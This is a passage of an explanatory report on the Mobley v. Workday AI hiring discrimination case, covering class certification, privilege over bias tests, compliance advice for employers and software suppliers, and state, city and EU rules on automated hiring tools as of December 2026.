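The plaintiffs filed their motion on 14 September 2026, eight months after the original deadline. According to Duane Morris, the proposed class covers applicants whom Workday's AI tools screened, ranked, scored, shortlisted or rejected, with subclasses for race, sex, age and disability. The plaintiffs argue that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can decide "in one stroke" whether it produces unequal results. Their argument about the cost of individual suits helps them meet the requirement that a class action be better than separate cases.

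The subclasses address a possible conflict of interest. If an employer always interviews 40 people, a change to the software that moves older white men up the list may push younger Black applicants down it, so each group needs someone to argue for its interests. The disability subclass is much harder to define than the race and sex subclasses, because the court might have to examine a person's health to find out whether she belongs to it.

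Workday replied on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the proposed classes "sweep in millions of applicants" for thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers over six years. Workday argues that a court would have to decide separately for each job whether the company acted as the employer's agent. Hoff (2026) sums up the argument as a claim that the applicants can't show the tools affected them in the same way.

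On the same day, Workday asked Lin to decertify the age collective. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 members, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to Workday. The first claim, if true, is a serious problem because the collective's definition requires members to have been scored. But a lack of evidence wouldn't show that they weren't scored, since the records belong to employers and the court has accepted Workday's position that it can't freely open them. Workday can fairly say that the plaintiffs accepted this burden in August 2025 and were slow to act on it.

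### One system or hundreds of employers

Both sides rely on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, in which the Supreme Court in 2011 rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who worked for Walmart. The women said the company discriminated in pay and promotion, but Walmart had left most of those decisions to local managers. The Court saw no common answer to why each woman had missed a raise or a promotion, since thousands of managers had made the decisions for their own reasons. Boursorama reports that Workday makes the same point in its brief, arguing that shared questions aren't enough if a group trial can't produce shared answers.

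*Dukes* also contains the plaintiffs' best argument. The Court repeated an earlier statement that if an employer uses a biased test, a class of all applicants it might have harmed would clearly share a common question. Lin quoted that statement in May 2025. So the dispute is partly about whether a Spotlight grade is more like a biased test or a manager's discretion.

Spotlight grades applicants without a recruiter's involvement, so the grade is like a test. Recruiters' use of the grades looks more like the Walmart case, because recruiters differ in how closely they follow them. A single trial could establish whether Spotlight gives older or Black applicants lower grades for the same kinds of job, but not how those grades affected each applicant at hundreds of companies.

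*Stockwell v. City and County of San Francisco*, a 2014 Ninth Circuit decision, helps the plaintiffs with the first of these. Police officers over 40 challenged a change in how their department chose people for promotion. The trial judge refused to certify a class, partly because the officers' statistics were weak. The Ninth Circuit reversed because whether the change had an unlawful effect on older officers was a question with the same answer for all of them, and if their statistics were inadequate, all their claims would fail.

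The same reasoning weakens some of Workday's objections. If the plaintiffs' expert combined employers in a misleading way, that might be a reason for the whole class to lose at trial rather than a reason to reject the class. But *Stockwell* concerned one department and one change of policy, and the Ninth Circuit decided only that the officers had a common question. It sent the case back so the trial judge could consider the other requirements, including whether common questions outweighed individual ones.

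Workday's case is strongest on that requirement. Even if Spotlight's grades are unequal, Workday can defend them as job-related, and that defence may vary by job because a nursing licence or a programming language may be essential for one and irrelevant for another. The court would also have to work out who lost money. In *Dukes* the justices unanimously held that Walmart was entitled to individual hearings on lost pay, and they refused to let the plaintiffs replace these with a calculation from a sample.

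Whether one trial can decide if Workday was an agent depends on the test Lin uses. Under her 2024 wording, recommending or rejecting candidates is enough, so one trial can probably decide the question for everyone Workday's tools graded. Chang's test would also require her to ask how closely recruiters followed the grades. She would then need evidence from each employer, and a single class would be very hard to justify.

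The plaintiffs' proposal seems too broad. A court can't easily give one answer for three tools with different inputs, and someone whom Fetch never listed has little in common with someone who got a D. Separate classes for each tool, limited to people with a recorded score, would fit *Dukes* and *Stockwell* much better. The court would decide only whether the scores have an unlawful effect and whether Workday must change the tool. Rule 23 lets a judge certify particular issues and leave individual losses for later. This approach would still depend on records of who received a score.

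### What the possible rulings would mean for applicants

Lin hasn't ruled on either request, and she may take weeks or months to rule after the hearing on 9 March 2027. The table is based on the assumption that she will approve or refuse all the proposed subclasses together.

| Ruling | Race, sex and disability claims | Age claims of people who joined | Age claims of people who didn't join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
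| Class approved, collective kept | Continue for everyone in the class | Continue under federal and California law | Continue under California law |
| Class approved, collective broken up | Continue for everyone in the class | Continue as a group under California law only | Continue under California law |
| Class refused, collective kept | Continue only for the named plaintiffs | Continue under federal law | Need separate suits |
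| Class refused, collective broken up | Continue only for the named plaintiffs | Need separate suits, apart from the named plaintiffs | Need separate suits |

A 52-year-old applicant who missed the March 2026 deadline may therefore still be part of the case. If Lin approves the age subclass under California law, the applicant would belong to it automatically if she fits the definition. Lin could also approve the subclasses for race and sex, which the expert's figures concern, and refuse the ones for age and disability.

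If Lin refuses the class, applicants who want to continue would have to act quickly. The Supreme Court's rule in *American Pipe* (1974) pauses the time limit for suing for members of a proposed class while the court considers it, but the limit resumes after a refusal. Members of a broken-up collective would face a similar problem, and Workday would probably argue that many had waited too long. Lin's August 2025 order already told the lawyers to discuss whether Mobley's filing date counts for the people who joined him.

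The losing side has 14 days to ask the Ninth Circuit to review a decision on the class, and the court can decline. Neither side has a similar right to ask for early review of a decision on the collective. If Lin approves a large class, Workday would have to weigh a settlement against a trial over vacancies at hundreds of employers. If she refuses to approve either a class or a collective, the four named plaintiffs could still go to trial, but they would have to pay for the same analysis of the software and could recover only their own losses.

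## What employers and software suppliers have to do

Using another company's software doesn't release employers from discrimination law, so they don't need to wait for Lin's next ruling to know their duties. *Mobley* may settle whether the supplier is liable too, but a supplier that waits could spend years without collecting evidence about its own product. Most of the published advice comes from law firms that defend employers, so it focuses more on limiting liability than on fixing a biased tool.

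### Find out which features are on

An employer should start by listing which AI features are turned on, for which jobs and locations, since when, and who sees the results. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday says customers configure the features themselves, so an employer can't count on Workday to know how it uses them.

The list is easy to get wrong because customers on Workday's newer contracts don't have to opt in to Candidate Skills Match, and one organisation may use several recruiting platforms. The Spokesman-Review reported that Johns Hopkins planned to handle its health system's recruiting in Workday while its university also used other platforms.

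The employer then has to decide whether to use each feature or turn it off. The worst choice is to keep generating scores that nobody looks at, because they don't help recruiters and still create a record for someone to sue over. Turning a feature off protects only future applicants, so the employer should record the date it did so.

Suppliers should tell customers when an update changes how a tool scores people. Otherwise, a company that tested Spotlight in the spring and switched to the language-model version in August would be relying on a test of a different product.

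### Test the results at each stage

Suppose 900 applicants under 40 and 900 aged 40 or over pass an employer's knockout questions. The software gives a good grade to 450 of the younger applicants and 300 of the older ones, and recruiters then interview 90 from each group. An employer that compares only interview numbers will find no disparity, although the software gave good grades to 150 fewer older applicants than younger ones. Under *Teal*, equal interview numbers may not excuse an earlier screen that shut people out.

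The employer can compare real results by group, as in this example, or send in matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the graduation year. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, describes running matched applications through the whole process, so that they are scored, routed and reviewed by recruiters as real applications would be. Matched applications work even if real applicants haven't stated their race or age, but they reveal only the proxies the tester thought to change. Real results can reveal a disparity that nobody expected. An employer with enough applicants should do both, and repeat them after each major update.

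Companies should also decide in advance how they will respond to a bad result, because the obvious remedies may be illegal. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial gap in its results, without strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. Dropping an unnecessary requirement or changing the tool before the next vacancy opens is safer than altering the results for a past vacancy.

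### Can a company keep its tests secret?

When a company tests its own software, the results may become the best evidence against it. Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, can sometimes keep those results from the other side.

Mobley's lawyers have wanted Workday's tests since at least the spring of 2025. They also asked which groups the people in Workday's bias-testing data belonged to. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Beeler accepted this in a discovery order of 19 May 2025. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to make Workday hand over its testing code, the results and the underlying data, but she refused on 29 May.

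The plaintiffs had a good argument. Under *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, and code written by data scientists doesn't much resemble a communication with a lawyer. Beeler accepted the principle but thought it didn't apply, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. An in-house lawyer had stated that Workday's attorneys chose the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that Workday had never given the results to a regulator. Beeler relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia, which held that raw data isn't privileged but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

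The lawyers' close involvement was essential to the ruling. In *AI Governance*, Favro contrasts it with a ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, where a party tried to withhold a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs. That court found that the spreadsheet was a business document and that lawyers' apparent involvement didn't make it privileged.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing its 2023 Spotlight data to an outside auditor. Maatman and colleagues report that Beeler held that mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed wasn't enough to lose the privilege. Lin upheld her decision on 24 June 2026, finding it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law."

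Raw applicant records aren't privileged, but accounts differ on whether the plaintiffs got any from Workday. Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, whose article PYMNTS summarises, write that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its audits, while Houston Harbaugh says Workday could withhold it. Both could be right if Norton Rose Fulbright means the original records and Houston Harbaugh means a selection that lawyers made from them.

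Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. These include its EEO-1 reports, the yearly counts of employees by job type, race and sex that large companies send to the EEOC. Because these reports don't count applicants, they can't be used to calculate a selection rate. The plaintiffs may learn more from Workday's filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which checks federal contractors and long required them to track applicants by race and sex.

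Readers will probably take Workday's public assurances about its testing, such as the one it gave ITPro, to mean that the tests found no harm. Under the ruling, the applicants can't check this. Workday kept the privilege partly because it hasn't argued in court that its tools are unbiased. If it cites favourable tests at trial, it will probably have to produce the data behind them.

Workday may need evidence of anti-bias testing. Orrick, which represents Workday, explains in *California's New AI Employment Rules* (2025) that such evidence, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim under California's 2025 regulations. A supplier that wants credit for careful testing will therefore have to disclose it, and it isn't clear how a court should treat tests that are kept secret.

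Houston Harbaugh advises companies to run confidential tests for their lawyers and keep them separate from any tests that regulators require. This makes sense as a defense strategy but is a poor way to fix software. Workday kept its privilege partly by limiting the results to people who needed them for legal advice, so the engineers who could correct a problem might never see them. A company can avoid this by running routine tests and sharing the results with its engineers and customers, though a plaintiff may read them too.

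### Decide who reviews rejections

Human review does little good if the reviewer just follows the software, as participants tended to do in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, know the main factors behind the software's output, have the authority and training to overrule the decision, and not "default to the system output". In hiring, the primary evidence would normally include the résumé.

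The law requires this review only when a rejected person asks for it, and only as far as is commercially reasonable. An employer that wants to catch mistakes has to decide how many other rejections to check. If Spotlight gives 180 of 300 applicants a C or D, reading all 180 résumés at three minutes each takes nine hours, while reading a random 30 takes an hour and a half. If the reviewer would have interviewed three of those 30, roughly 18 of the 180 probably deserved an interview. The true number could be from about 4 to 48, so the employer should combine samples from many similar vacancies before drawing conclusions.

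The check will fail if the reviewer sees the grade first, or reads the résumés after the employer has filled the job. Real review also benefits suppliers, because it makes them less likely to be agents under Chang's test, which leaves more of the responsibility with the employer.

### Keep records of scores as well as applications

An employer should save each score or grade, the version of the software, the settings at the time, who saw the result and what that person did next. Without those records, nobody can tell what led to a rejection.

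CDF Labor Law, a firm that defends employers, advises in *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) that saving only the application forms is no longer enough. The firm warns that a court or agency may infer a disparity if the employer kept no data on its results by group. Such data could also clear the employer, which is a reason to keep it even if nobody has complained.

The legal minimum for keeping records may be too short. California requires employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. An employer following a four-year rule could have deleted a September 2020 application in September 2024, almost eight months before Judge Lin approved an age-discrimination collective reaching back to September 2020. Once an employer expects a lawsuit or receives a subpoena, it has to stop routine deletion of relevant records. Recruiters also change grades, so the system should keep both the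 original grade and the changed one.

### Settle in the contract who tests and who pays

Workday avoided producing applicants' records partly because its contracts give each customer ownership of its own data. Maatman and colleagues report that when the plaintiffs subpoenaed employers, some told them to ask Workday instead. A contract should specify who answers such requests, how quickly, and who pays to extract the data.

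Employers and suppliers want different contract terms. CDF Labor Law tells employers to negotiate access to their scoring data and the results of any bias tests. Another defense firm, Fisher Phillips, tells employers in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* to ask how a supplier tests for bias and to get contractual assurances about discrimination. Favro suggests that companies holding customers' data limit their own rights to obtain and use it.

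Testing usually requires both companies, because the supplier knows how the model works and the employer has the applicants' answers about race and sex. A contract in which each party promises to "comply with the law" doesn't specify who will do the testing. A better contract would name the tests, set the dates and require the supplier to help investigate a bad result. If a supplier refuses to share any results, the employer should budget for its own test or choose another tool.

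Companies usually settle who pays through an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover the other's losses. It may be worth little to an employer if the supplier is small or the contract caps the amount. With a $200,000 cap, for example, the employer would still have to pay $1.8 million of a $2 million judgment. An indemnity also doesn't stop an applicant from suing either company.

Colorado will soon void some of these promises. Under its new law, courts must divide fault between the supplier and the employer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination under state law. If a court finds a supplier 60% at fault for a $1 million loss, a clause that makes the employer pay the supplier's $600,000 will be void. The law makes an exception if the supplier provided the required documentation and the employer used the tool in a way the supplier hadn't intended or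 marketed. Both companies can still buy insurance. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that advises businesses, says the change means companies must review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately. The ban concerns Colorado discrimination law, so it wouldn't directly void an indemnity for the federal and California claims in *Mobley*.

### State, city and EU rules in December 2026

California's FEHA regulations have covered automated hiring decisions since 1 October 2025. They confirm that employers and other covered entities can break the law by using such a system, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). It also says the regulations confirm that a test or puzzle game that reveals a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. Proskauer's *California's New AI Employment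 Regulations Are Set to Go Into Effect* (2025), another defense firm's summary, says the definition of an employer's "agent" includes companies hired to screen applicants. Orrick thinks this definition mostly restates *Raines* and probably covers few new companies. The rules don't require bias testing.

**New York City.** Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits and tell candidates that they use them (Alston & Bird, 2025). An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the previous year. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and the law doesn't set a score that the tool must reach.

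An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other employment decisions, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions, but they don't have to commission an audit.

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. Legislators delayed it to June 2026, and in April a federal court stayed its enforcement after xAI sued, according to National Law Review. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that no longer requires impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

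From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require suppliers to document their tools' uses, training data and limits, and to notify customers of important updates. Employers must tell applicants about a tool that materially influences decisions and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain its role. Both must keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 companies will normally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Draft rules from August 2026 set more detailed standards for human review and for when a tool "materially influences" a decision, Byte Back (2026) reports. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

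The European Union's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, check their data and design the software for human oversight. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants about its use. These duties were to start in August 2026, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act, as Goodwin notes. The European Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest start date for high-risk uses such as hiring.

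### Other ways to hold companies accountable

The plaintiffs who sued Eightfold AI in January 2026 compare an applicant's score to a credit report. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them for employers, and employers need a person's permission to obtain one. If the law covers Eightfold's scores, applicants could claim $100 to $1,000 each for a willful violation without proving that they lost a job. But the law is aimed at secrecy and errors, so a supplier could disclose every score and correct every mistake even if its tool still ranked older people lower.

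*Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in federal court in Michigan in August 2025, is a suit against an employer rather than a software supplier. Arshon Harper, a Black IT worker, says the broadcaster used screening software from iCIMS in rejecting him for about 150 jobs. He alleges both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Suing the employer avoids the argument over whether a supplier counts as an employer's agent, and one company should have the records of all his applications. But a ruling against Sirius XM wouldn't require iCIMS to change its software for other customers.

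The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, was much simpler. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered the alleged rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to a group of more than 200 rejected applicants, or at most about $1,800 each. The alleged rule was a simple age cutoff that didn't require AI, although news reports often call this the first AI hiring settlement. The case therefore offers little guidance on proving that a model disadvantages older people through proxies for age. The EEOC is now unlikely to bring a disparate impact case of that kind. In September 2025 it told staff to close all disparate impact investigations, according to Maatman and colleagues.

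### Has the case changed who is accountable?

Black Enterprise wrote that the case could set a landmark precedent on suppliers' liability, and IBTimes UK wrote that it could reshape how employers use AI in recruitment. It could do both, but Lin's orders so far don't bind other judges. A final judgment would bind Workday and the people in the case, and an order to change its tools could affect thousands of employers. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind the federal courts in nine western states. Many large class actions settle, and a settlement would set no precedent on the agent theory or the age claim.

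The claim also overstates *Mobley*'s role in changing the law. *Raines* exposed companies that screen applicants to direct liability in California before Lin ruled on any motion in this case. Colorado's legislators have now written suppliers' liability into a statute. Their law exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. This is close to Lin's comparison, but that doesn't show that they took it from her.

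It is harder to tell what has changed in practice. Law firms are urging clients to rewrite their contracts, but it is unclear whether they have. Workday's optional version of Spotlight now explains its grades, but the lawsuit need not be the reason, because this would help employers in Colorado give rejected applicants the explanations that the state will require. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These apply to general liability policies, but companies normally insure against hiring discrimination under a separate policy. Employers should check that policy for similar exclusions, and suppliers should check that theirs covers claims by people who applied for jobs with their customers.
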